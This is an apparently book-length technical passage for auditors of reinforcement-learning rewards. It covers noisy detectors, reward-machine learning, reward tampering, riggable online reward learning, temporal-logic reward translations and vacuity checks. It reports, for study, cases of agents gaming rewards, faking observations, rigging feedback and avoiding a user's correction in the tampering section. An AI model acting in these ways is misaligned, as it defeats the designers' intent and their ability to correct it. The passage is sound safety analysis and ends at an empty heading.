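### Counting the same evidence twice

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, found that keeping a probability for every machine state instead of committing to one can also fail. Their agents receive correct rewards during training but have to estimate the machine state from unreliable detectors.

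In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose it gives a square a 0.3 chance of containing gold. After one dig there, the probability that the robot has gold is 0.3. If the update rule treats each further dig in the same square as new evidence, the estimate after $k$ digs is $1 - 0.7^k$, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. But the square either contains gold or it doesn't, so the estimate should stay at 0.3.

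Agents that used this rule dug repeatedly in the same square. In another task, an agent had to make sure a kitchen was clean before leaving the house. It often stayed in the foyer without looking at the kitchen, while its estimated probability that somebody had already done all the chores kept rising.

Agents that kept a single best guess made different mistakes. The mining robot often dug in a square that it gave a 0.6 chance of containing gold but that held pyrite, then went straight to the depot. In a driving task, the agent often reversed through a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the light's colour, and a single best guess couldn't represent that doubt.

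The method that worked best trains a network to predict the machine state from the whole history, so the network can learn which readings repeat the same evidence. In all four test environments, it performed about as well as an agent with perfect detectors. However, it needs training runs labelled with the true machine states (2,000 episodes in each of the three larger environments) and a new network for each reward machine. Li and colleagues warn that it may work badly if some machine transitions rarely appear in the data. This matters for an audit because an exploit may depend on a rare transition.

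In these experiments the rewards came from the true events, so the double counting was only a mistake. Digging again in the same square wasted time and earned nothing. If the reward comes from the estimate instead, double counting can become an exploit.

Prob-IRM, the method Parac and colleagues use for noisy detectors, rewards each step by the increase in the estimated probability that the task is complete, minus the increase in the estimated probability that it has failed for good. They show how the estimate can go wrong in an office with two coffee machines on 108 squares. If the coffee detector were right 99% of the time on every square, one visit to each square would produce about 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false ones, so the probability that a detection is correct is only 0.65. If the robot stays where it is and the detector fires twice more, the estimate rises to 0.88 and then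 0.96, although the repeated detections add no new information.

Suppose the robot now enters the office and the office detector is certain. Under the published formula, the robot earns 0.65 after one detection and 0.96 after three. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the 0.96 reward is worth 0.94 after the two-step delay, so the robot gains by waiting. If the detector had a persistent fault on some other square, the robot could earn nearly the full reward by waiting there, without any coffee. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate but found that it had little practical effect in their experiments.

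### Learning the machine from unreliable labels

Methods for learning a reward machine from clean data tend to add structure to the machine to account for each detector error. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) introduced Prob-IRM to avoid this and tested it in grid worlds. The 2026 version also handles continuous environments.

1. For each recorded run, sample ten clean versions, including each event with the probability that the detector gives it.
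2. Search for a machine that is simple and correctly sorts these versions into successes, failures and unfinished runs. A version that doesn't fit adds a penalty but doesn't rule the machine out.
3. Train the agent with that machine, and learn a new one if the machine's predictions of how episodes end become too inaccurate.

Parac and colleagues report results at "sensor confidences" of 100%, 90% and 80%, meaning the probability that a reported event is real. With two coffee machines on 108 squares, even 80% confidence requires a detector that is right about 99.5% of the time, because it could give a false alarm on so many squares.

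Prob-IRM performed as well as a correct handwritten machine at all three confidence levels when the task was to deliver coffee, or coffee and mail. It also solved three tasks that involved touching moving balls in a required order. When the robot had to visit four places in order, Prob-IRM's performance fell at 80% confidence, mainly because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that ignores noise did well in the office tasks with perfect detectors but much worse with noisy ones.

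Most of these tests added noise only to the detector for the first event in the task. Several other experiments show where the method is likely to break:

- Longer tasks were much harder. At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, got worse at four, and mostly failed at five. If each event has an 80% chance of being right, a run of three has a 51% chance of containing no error and a run of five has 33%, so the learner sees fewer and fewer clean successes.
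- With noise on the coffee, office and decoration detectors, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. The handwritten machine can go straight from the start to success if both coffee and office appear in one step. Small errors in both detectors therefore added a little probability of success on every step, which could end the episode too early.
- Treating an event as certain whenever its probability passes a threshold worked with a threshold of 0.7 and failed completely with 0.9. At 80% confidence, no report ever reaches 0.9, so the learner saw no events at all.
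- With detectors trained on 1,000 random episodes, neither the learned machine nor the handwritten one reached the best performance. Detectors for decorations were the least reliable, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.59, against 0.94 for coffee.

The method also assumes that we always know whether an episode succeeded or failed. If another unreliable detector supplies that label, these results don't apply. Finally, a learner that can discard examples as noise may discard rare but genuine ones. Prob-IRM reduces this risk by generating extra examples from the previous machine, but this helps only with behaviour that machine already covered.

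### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

A capable agent might cause errors deliberately to increase its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of doing this. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by changing its code or influencing the feedback that trains it. Or it can tamper with the function's inputs, so that a correct function receives false information about the world. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Neither category includes an agent that merely takes advantage of a badly designed reward, as the solar robot did by alternating between panels.

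In a reward machine, changing the table of rewards is tampering with the function, and fooling the coffee detector is tampering with the function's inputs. Changing the stored machine state could count as either because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, what counts as tampering with the function depends on which parts of the environment one regards as the reward function. An auditor can avoid that question by checking access to the stored state separately.

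The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward on each step is the number of diamonds in that area minus the number of rocks in it.

In the first version, one stored number sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock. Both start with the wrong values, which reward rocks instead of diamonds. Visiting the user corrects both numbers, but the agent can switch either number between −1 and +1 by standing on that number's square. An ordinary reward-maximising agent gets the most reward by setting both numbers to +1 and collecting rocks as well as diamonds.

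In the second version, the reward function is correct but counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and it can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain square. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

### What a reward on the whole history can prevent

Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward that depends on the full history of actions and observations can remove the incentive to tamper with the inputs. As shown earlier, such a reward can make any chosen policy optimal, here by rewarding the agent only while it follows that policy. In the second version of the grid, the agent would get a reward only if it goes up one square, then right, and then stops. If it leaves this route to add a fake diamond, it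 gets no reward, however many diamonds it appears to see.

This result has two limits. First, a reward function that rewards only one policy has little practical use, because anyone who could write it could usually program the policy directly. Designers want a reward function that detects when a task is finished and lets the agent find an efficient way to do it. Such a function is hard to design when the agent can influence the evidence that the task is finished.

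Second, a history-based reward doesn't in general stop an agent from tampering with the reward function. Once the agent replaces the function, the original can no longer withhold reward. The argument also depends on an accurate history, so it fails if the agent can edit the log.

For the second limit, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, even if that function may change later. The agent then gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. But an agent that expects its future self to follow a changed function has a reason to prevent the change, so in the first version of the grid it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if the function will never change doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. The guarantee for this second agent requires, among other things,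 that the stored reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. A designer can combine this approach with a history-based reward to cover both kinds of tampering.

They also consider rewards based on the agent's own estimate of the world's state. Such a reward works only if the estimate tracks the task and the reward function reads the estimate correctly. The coffee estimate that rises while the robot stands still fails the first condition, even without tampering.

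### Rewards that the agent learns as it goes

Some systems learn their reward function while the agent is acting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a reward model on a user's feedback while the agent trains on that model's rewards. The reward memory then consists of the feedback received so far, and the agent's behaviour affects what goes into it.

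Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that make this dangerous. A learning process is riggable if the agent can change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. More precisely, let $\bar{R}_h$ be the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on after a complete history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

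$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, \bar{R}_h$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from every point in the run. A process is influenceable if the learned reward depends on what the agent does, and not only on facts about the environment that the agent discovers. Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable processes are not riggable.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier way to earn reward.

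| What the child expects | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Decides the career if they disagree, but the average stays the same | Influenceable but unriggable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

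Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a small grid world. Reaching a pile of money earns 10 under the banker reward, reaching a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward, and any other step subtracts 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one and trained agents in several situations.

If the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the agent could go straight to the money for a reward of 9.9. Instead, it walks to the mother first and earns 9.5, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions.

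If both parents will say doctor, the agent asks neither. It stays undecided between the two reward functions and takes the money, which it calculates is worth 4.9 but is worth −0.1 under the correct reward function.

Preventing rigging is not enough. In the unriggable case, the agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects to earn 5.2 but really earns 2.45, because the parents disagree half the time. An agent that accepts only the mother's answer earns 5.0.

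To avoid both problems, the learned reward must depend only on facts that the agent's actions can't change. Armstrong and colleagues' general method is to choose a fixed default policy and have the agent maximise the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. An agent that already knows her answer can then act on it without asking, and an agent that doesn't know it gains nothing by asking the father instead.

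This safeguard makes the system harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a designer has to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent using the default-policy method may ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. An uninfluenceable agent may also still use unacceptable means to get information, such as forcibly interrogating the user. If developers want to keep the ability to correct a running system, as most will, the auditor should find out how much the agent can affect who gives feedback, when they give it and what they see.

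### Questions for each detector and each stored value

For each detector, an auditor should ask:

- How often does it miss an event, how often does it invent one, and how many times does it run in an episode?
- Does it repeat the same mistake in the same situation? Holding the agent still for 100 readings will show whether the errors are independent.
- How accurate is it on the trained agent's own runs? If false coffee reports come from just one of 108 squares, a randomly moving robot will rarely trigger them, but a trained one may go straight there.
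- Can the agent change the report without changing the thing reported?
- What does one error cost? The auditor can take a recorded run, add or remove one event at a time, and recompute the return. A four-step run with two kinds of event has only eight such changes.

For each stored value, the questions are:

- Who or what can write to it, including users, other programs and the agent's own tools?
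- What corrects a wrong value, and how much reward can the agent collect before that happens?
- Does the reward use the true value or an estimate, and can the agent raise the estimate by repeating an observation?
- Does the agent have its own copy, and what does it do when the copies disagree?
- If the value comes from feedback, would asking a different person, asking later or not asking at all change the reward that the agent expects to learn?

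## Turning a temporal-logic specification into a reward

For most of the reward functions examined so far, a designer chose by hand what to record and what to reward. The designer can instead state what should happen as a formula in temporal logic, and software can derive the reward function and its memory from that formula. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2021) compares hand-written rewards to assembly code and this approach to compiling a program from a more readable language. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal et al., 2025) also recommends formulas, because designing good rewards by hand is tedious and error-prone.

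The agent still maximises the derived reward, not the formula, so the translation needs to be checked separately. In *Mungojerrie*, a translation is valid if every policy that is optimal under the reward also has the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. An early translation fails this test. Some later ones pass only if the designer sets a parameter correctly, and the correct value depends on the unknown environment.

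### Formulas about the past

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) attaches rewards to formulas that look backwards. Its logic has operators such as "previously" (one step ago), "once" (at some time up to now) and "since". The agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the formula is true of the run so far. Because the formula refers only to the past and present, the code can always evaluate it immediately.

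Even "reach the office" has several readings. The table gives the returns for three behaviours, with a reward of 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and discounting from the first arrival.

| The robot earns 1 on each step when it | Stays in the office | Leaves for good | Steps out and in forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| is in the office | 10 | 1 | 5.26 |
| is in the office for the first time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| has been in the office at some time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
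| is in the office and wasn't one step ago | 1 | 1 | 5.26 |

The formula in the last row is the simplest case of one that Bacchus and colleagues suggest for rewarding a goal periodically without encouraging the agent to stay there. It creates a positive reward cycle, because the robot earns most by repeatedly leaving the goal and returning. Bacchus and colleagues point out a related fault in a formula for "coffee delivered within $k$ steps of a request", which lets one request earn several rewards. They fix this by adding the condition that nobody has delivered coffee since the request.

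Their algorithm derives the reward memory by working backwards from each formula to what must have been true one step earlier. Suppose the reward requires Q now and P two steps ago. The record must then include whether P held one step ago, because that fact will be two steps old on the next step. If P and Q are the only facts, the environment has 4 states and the expanded process has 12. A reward for "P held $n$ steps ago" needs $2^n$ records, or 1,024 when $n = 10$.

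### Payments that would depend on the future

LTL formulas normally describe the future, which many designers find more natural than describing the past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* therefore adds a symbol, \$, to forward-looking logic, meaning "the agent receives the reward now". For example, "G(delivery → \$)" rewards every delivery. The software gives the reward only when the formula would otherwise be false.

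To reward only the first delivery, the designer writes "no delivery until (delivery and \$)". (This "until" is weaker than the usual one and allows the delivery never to come.) The software rewrites the formula after every step:

1. On a step without a delivery, the formula stays the same.
2. On the first step with a delivery, the formula would become false without a payment, so the robot earns the reward.
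3. After that payment the formula reduces to "true". It can't become false any more, so later deliveries earn nothing.

The current version of the formula is the reward memory, and here it has two possible values.

This notation also allows rewards that no program could give at the right time. "X office → \$" gives a reward now if the robot will be in the office on the next step. If the robot's moves sometimes fail, nobody can know that yet. Another formula requires a reward either for every step in the office or for every step outside it, without specifying which. Thiébaux and colleagues call a formula *reward-normal* if it has neither fault, and their method accepts only such formulas. An algorithm can decide whether a formula is reward-normal, and some simple ways of building formulas guarantee it.

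Reward-normality does not guarantee that the reward serves the designer's aim. The paper's reward-normal examples include a version of the formula that rewards stepping out and in.

### From formula to automaton to reward

For finite runs, the usual translation has four steps. The coffee formula, F(coffee and F office), shows how they work.

1. Work out what remains to be done after each event. At the start, the whole formula remains. After the robot gets coffee, only "F office" remains, and after it reaches the office, nothing does.
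2. Turn each distinct remainder into a state of an automaton, a finite-state machine with some states marked as accepting. A run satisfies the formula if it ends in an accepting state. This automaton has three states, which match $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the hand-written reward machine, and only the last is accepting.
3. Attach rewards to the states. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, describe the standard choice, which is 1 in accepting states and 0 in all others.
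4. Combine the automaton with the environment into the product process, and train on that.

*LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) gives a construction of this type with strong guarantees about the size of the result and about combining several formulas. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) translates LTL and other formal languages into a common form, reward machines.

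The automaton in step 2 is an exact translation, but step 3 can change the meaning. For example, "G(coffee → F office)" requires the robot to take any coffee it collects to the office. Its automaton is in an accepting state whenever the robot has no undelivered coffee, including at the start. Under the standard choice with $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that never fetches coffee receives 1 on every step, for a return of about 10 over a long episode. A robot that follows the four-step delivery route receives nothing for the three steps on which it has undelivered coffee, so its return is about $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. Both runs satisfy the formula (the idle one only vacuously), but the idle run has the higher return.

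Paying only at the end removes this bias against the delivery. If every episode lasts exactly $N$ steps and the agent earns 1 on the last step for satisfying the formula, then

$$\text{expected return} = \gamma^{N-1} \times P(\text{formula satisfied}),$$

and the best policy under the reward is also the best under the formula. The drawback is that the agent gets no feedback before the end. If the agent can end the episode early, $N$ depends on its behaviour, and the designer has to set $\gamma = 1$ to keep the guarantee.

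### Büchi and Rabin acceptance

An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance has to depend on what keeps happening.

A Büchi automaton marks some of its transitions as accepting, and accepts a run if it takes them infinitely often. For the specification "visit the office again and again", the accepting transitions are the ones on which the robot enters the office.

A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a set of good transitions and a set of bad ones. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, good transitions keep happening forever and bad ones eventually stop. For "eventually stay in the office forever", steps inside the office are good and steps outside it are bad. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula, so early work used Rabin automata.

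### A reward that misses the specification

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues turned Rabin acceptance directly into a reward. Their scheme uses one Rabin pair at a time, rewarding its good transitions and penalising its bad ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, every reward-maximising policy does too, given a suitable pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives two small counterexamples to this claim.

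The first example has four rooms in a square, and the robot starts in one of them. It may settle in either neighbouring room, A or B, but must never enter the room diagonally opposite its start. On each step it can rest or move. A move takes it to the other room in its row with probability $p$ and to the other room in its column with probability $1-p$. The best policy is to move once and then rest forever, which satisfies the formula with certainty.

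The Rabin automaton has one pair for settling in A and another for settling in B, and the designer has to pick one in advance. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and the designer picks A. If the first move takes the robot to B, resting there counts as failure under the chosen pair, so the robot does better by moving again. That takes it back to the start half the time and into the forbidden room the other half. Its probability $x$ of reaching A satisfies

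$$x = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5\,x,$$

so $x = 2/3$. The pair for B gives the same number. Whichever pair the designer picks, the policy with the highest reward satisfies the formula two times in three, when a perfect policy was available.

The other counterexample shows that choosing the right pair isn't always enough, because the reward depends on how often accepting transitions occur. Suppose one policy always takes an accepting transition every tenth step, while under another, half of the runs take one on every step and the other half never do. The first policy is certain to satisfy the formula and earns 0.1 per step. The second satisfies it in only half of its runs but earns 0.5 per step on average.

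### The repaired scheme

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a Büchi automaton that is deterministic except for a single guess about when to move to its final part. The agent makes this guess as an extra action. These automata can express everything that Rabin automata can, and the designer doesn't have to choose a Rabin pair.

They also changed the reward. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, the run moves with probability $1-\zeta$ to an absorbing state, where it stays and the agent collects the reward. The agent therefore tries to maximise its probability of reaching that state. A run with $k$ accepting transitions reaches it with probability $1-\zeta^k$, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however rare those transitions are.

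This leaves a small reward for runs that pass through some accepting transitions and then fail. With $\zeta = 0.99$, ten accepting transitions on the way to failure give a probability of 9.6%. Hahn and colleagues proved that the best policy under the reward is also the best under the formula whenever $\zeta$ is close enough to 1. A sufficient condition is

$$(1-\zeta)\, f < d,$$

where $f$ is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any policy takes before the run settles into its long-term pattern, and $d$ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. If $f = 20$ and $d = 0.05$, any $\zeta$ above 0.9975 works. Both $f$ and $d$ depend on the environment, so a designer who doesn't know the environment can't calculate them. The exception is a formula that some policy satisfies with certainty, for which every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 is valid.

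Even then, a poor choice of $\zeta$ can mislead training. In one test, the agent chose between two chains of states. One had accepting transitions throughout but ended in failure, while the other had none until its successful end. In theory the second chain is better at every $\zeta$. But at $\zeta = 0.5$, 20 accepting transitions give the failing chain an estimated value of 0.999999, which a learning algorithm can't distinguish from 1. Training with low values of $\zeta$ treated the two chains as equally good and produced a policy that succeeded half the time, whereas policies trained with high values always succeeded.

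The choice of automaton also affects which policy the agent learns. *Mungojerrie* compares two automata for the same formula in an environment with 108 decision points. After 2,000 episodes, training with one reliably found a policy that always succeeded, while training with the other usually found one that succeeded half the time. This was probably because a long misleading stretch at the start led the agent to make the automaton's guess too early.

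### The discounting fault

The repaired scheme reduces a specification to the probability of reaching a goal. Standard training algorithms then discount the reward for reaching that goal, which again favors reaching it sooner.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and earns a reward of 1 on the step after it arrives. A safe route always reaches the goal in 20 steps. A risky route gets there in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never arrives.

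| | Probability of success | Return at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Return at $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | $0.99^{20} = 0.818$ | $0.999^{20} = 0.980$ |
| Risky route | 0.9 | $0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$ | $0.9 \times 0.999 = 0.899$ |

The robot takes the worse route at $\gamma = 0.99$ and the better one at $\gamma = 0.999$, switching at about 0.9945, where $\gamma^{19} = 0.9$. But for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, the reward favours the worse route in some environment. If the risky route worked 99% of the time, for example, it would return 0.989 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and the robot would take it again. The designer would then need a discount factor above 0.9995.

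Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) note in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that published methods for turning LTL into discounted rewards preserve the best policies only if the designer knows parameters that depend on the environment's transition probabilities. A designer who doesn't know them can't simply set the discount factor $\gamma$ very close to 1 to be safe, because most algorithms for discounted rewards become increasingly unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1, according to Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

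For a task with a deadline, the simplest remedy is to remove discounting. If the robot has 100 steps and receives a reward of 1 for arriving at any step within that limit, its expected return equals its probability of arriving in time.

Some rewards favour a risky choice at every discount factor. In an example from *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), a robot patrols four corner rooms and earns a reward for each round. A dangling wire blocks the direct path between two of the rooms. The robot can go the long way round, or it can try to fix the wire and use the short route afterwards. Trying to fix the wire has a one in five chance of disabling the robot.

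Suppose each side of the square takes 10 steps, so a safe round takes 60 steps and a risky one takes 40. With a reward of 1 per round, the safe patrol averages $1/60$ per step and the risky patrol averages $0.8/40 = 1/50$. Discounting increases the risky patrol's advantage, but removing discounting doesn't help, because the reward counts rounds, whereas the designer wanted the robot to keep patrolling.

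### What an agent can learn with a guarantee

A better translation can't be expected to avoid all these parameters. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most formulas, no learning method can offer the usual guarantee without further assumptions. That guarantee, called PAC (probably approximately correct), requires an algorithm to take a limited number of samples and then output a policy that is, with high probability, almost as good as the best one. The number of samples can depend on the size of the environment and on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on unknown transition probabilities.

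They proved that an LTL formula has this guarantee if and only if, for some fixed N, the first N steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Reach the office within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the office" and "never enter the server room" don't.

The reason is that very rare events can decide the outcome. Suppose a robot has two buttons. On each press, one of them opens the office door with probability $p$, and the other locks the robot out forever with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. Repeatedly pressing the button that can open the door eventually succeeds with probability 1, however small $p$ is, while pressing the other never succeeds. The chance that $N$ presses reveal which button is which is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 presses reveal it about 1% of the time, and otherwise the robot has to guess.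 More presses would help, but for any fixed number of presses, the robot will still almost always have to guess if $p$ is small enough.

A discounted reward avoids this problem by making the guess unimportant. At $\gamma = 0.99$, pressing even the right button has an expected return of only about 0.0001, because the door will probably take a very long time to open. Pressing either button therefore comes within about 0.0001 of the best policy's return, so the algorithm meets its guarantee without learning how to open the door.

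*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for any accuracy $\varepsilon$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that runs with the same first $H$ steps always score within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Discounted reward machines meet this condition. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01 to the return. "Eventually reach the office" doesn't meet it, because for any $H$, two runs can have the same first $H$ steps and still score 0 and 1. An auditor should therefore check what a claimed guarantee covers, because a policy can be nearly optimal for the discounted reward and still take the risky route.

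The impossibility result concerns the worst case. *DeepLTL* (2024) reports that trained agents satisfied a wide range of formulas they had not trained on, including some about infinite runs. Designers can restore the guarantee by assuming more about the environment. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then the chance of never seeing a particular possible outcome in 1,000 tries of an action in the same state is at most about 4 in 100,000.

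### Discounting the logic itself

Alur and colleagues put the discount $\lambda$ inside the formula. In discounted LTL, a run gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. For "eventually office", the score is $\lambda^n$ if the robot arrives after $n$ steps. For "never enter the server room", it is $1-\lambda^n$ if the robot first enters after $n$ steps, and 1 if it never does. When two formulas are joined by "and", the run gets the lower of their two scores.

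This restores the PAC guarantee and keeps LTL's notation, but changes what the formulas mean. The two-route example gives the same result as before, with 0.818 for the safe route and 0.891 for the risky one at $\lambda = 0.99$. Safety rules change even more. A policy that always enters the server room after 500 steps scores $1-0.99^{500} = 0.993$, while a policy with a 1% chance of entering immediately, and no chance after that, scores 0.990. Under ordinary LTL, their success probabilities are 0 and 0.99, so discounting reverses their ranking.

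Formulas that no run can fully satisfy also produce odd behaviour. Suppose the robot must reach the office and never enter the server room, but the only way to the office is through the server room. Under ordinary LTL, every policy fails equally. Under discounted LTL, waiting lowers the score for reaching the office and raises the score for avoiding the server room. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the best policy is to stay out for about 69 steps, when both scores are roughly 0.5, and then go through.

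Alur and colleagues prove that if every operator in the formula has the same discount factor, some reward machine gives exactly the formula's score. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory, so an auditor can't assume the record will stay finite.

### Optimising the long-run average

Average reward per step does not favor speed, which removes one of the two faults. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every LTL formula can be translated to average reward in a way that preserves the best policies, without knowing the transition probabilities, provided the reward has memory.

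The paper's example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once shows why memory is necessary. After its visit, the car waits on the road forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for waiting. A car that never visits the station also waits forever, so a memoryless reward gives it the same average. A reward machine can count the visits and give 1 on every step while the count is exactly one.

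The general construction selects particular patterns of behaviour that satisfy the formula if repeated forever, and gives the full average reward only to runs that settle into one of them. If it instead gave a reward of 1 wherever success was still possible, an agent could stay there without ever completing the task. The machine has to read the environment's states and actions as well as the named events, so the designer needs a new machine for an environment with different states.

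This translation preserves the formula's meaning but not the PAC guarantee, since the agent finds the best policy only in the limit of endless training. Like the formula, the reward doesn't penalize delay, so a car that visits the station after a million steps has the same long-run average as one that goes at once. A designer who wants the visit soon has to put a deadline in the formula.

Kazemi and colleagues developed an average-reward method for agents that learn in one continuous run without resets. Their guarantee requires roughly that the agent can always get back to where it was, and it covers only formulas that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. A designer can convert any other formula by putting "eventually" in front of it, but this makes safety rules much weaker. For example, "never break a decoration" becomes "at some point, stop breaking decorations".

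### Putting the specification first

An omega-regular reward machine combines a reward machine with a Büchi automaton. Omega-regular specifications are a class of specifications over infinite runs that includes LTL. The agent first maximises its probability of satisfying the specification, and uses the discounted reward only to choose among policies that achieve that maximum. In the patrol example, the trained robot leaves the wire alone and takes the long way round. The reward can express ordinary preferences, such as collecting the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot.

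Under the strict order, no amount of reward can make up for even a tiny loss in the probability of success. A designer who would accept a one-in-a-million risk to double the robot's speed can't express that preference.

The order also doesn't stop an agent from collecting extra reward before it meets the specification. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* suggests adding the requirement that the boat in CoastRunners eventually finishes its race. But a boat that circles the targets for 1,000 laps and then finishes still meets this requirement. Each extra lap adds a little more reward, so no policy is exactly optimal. To remove the exploit, the requirement needs a deadline, such as a maximum number of steps.

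### Rewarding partial satisfaction

Another weakness is that a reward for full satisfaction gives the agent nothing to learn from until it succeeds. Adalat and Belardinelli address this with quantitative monitors for finite runs, in which each basic fact can have a value between 0 and 1, such as closeness to the office. "Eventually" takes the highest value so far, "always" takes the lowest, and "and" takes the lower of two values. The reward memory consists of registers that store these running maxima and minima, and the agent earns the formula's current value on each step.

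In the experiments, agents trained with these monitors completed at least as much of the task as agents trained with true-or-false monitors, and in some environments completed more and learned faster. The number of states and transitions in these monitors grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

The drawback is that the agent no longer maximises its probability of success. A policy that always reaches a value of 0.9 but never finishes outranks one that reaches a value of 1 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest. Giving the current value as a reward on every step can also encourage stalling. Suppose the robot is one square from the office, with a closeness of 0.9, and entering the office ends the episode. Entering earns 1, while waiting outside earns 0.9 on every step, or 9 in total at $\gamma = 0.9$ if the episode is long. The designer can prevent this by rewarding only increases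 in the register, so waiting earns nothing and entering earns the remaining 0.1.

The monitors treat safety rules separately. Once the agent has broken one, it receives a fixed reward of zero or less on every step for the rest of the run. This stops the agent from making up for a violation later, but it also removes any reason to behave well afterwards. A self-driving car that has run one red light loses no further reward by running the next. If the fixed reward is negative and the car can end the run early, for example by crashing, it gains by doing so as soon as possible. An auditor can test for both effects by starting runs just after a violation.

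## Checking whether a satisfied specification was ever put to the test

An agent can satisfy its specification in every run without ever facing the situation that the specification is about. The standard example is "every request is eventually granted", or G(request → F grant). A run with no requests satisfies this formula vacuously, however the agent would have handled one. The idle robot in the previous section also satisfied its formula vacuously, because it never fetched any coffee to deliver. An auditor can't tell from a 100% success rate whether the agent handles requests well or never gets any.

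The idea comes from model checking, in which software checks whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. If the formula fails, the software outputs a run that violates it, but if the formula holds, most tools give no further information. Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, argue that engineers should also be suspicious of a successful check, because they may have made a mistake in describing the system or writing the formula. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, call vacuity a serious problem in practice.

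Beer and colleagues gave the first formal treatment in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi generalised it. Their test replaces one part of the formula with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then checks whether the system still passes. The request formula has two such replacements:

- Replacing "grant" with "false" gives G(not request). A system that satisfies this never receives a request.
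- Replacing "request" with "true" gives G F grant. A system that satisfies this keeps granting, whether or not anybody asks.

The second result is often harmless. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a traffic light that must eventually turn green for every waiting car. Many lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting, and nothing is wrong with them. If a tool reports too many cases like this, engineers start to ignore its warnings.

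Ben-David and Kupferman therefore rank the warnings by how likely a random run is to satisfy the altered formula. In their random runs, each event happens with probability 1/2 at every step. The probability that an endless run contains no requests is 0, and the probability that it contains infinitely many grants is 1. In a ten-step episode, the probability of no requests is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. So a system that never receives a request is much more suspicious than one that keeps granting. In *Vacuity in practice* (2015), Ben-David, Copty and colleagues go further, reporting that in their experience a trigger that never occurs always indicates a problem in the system, its environment or the formula.

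### When avoiding the trigger is an exploit

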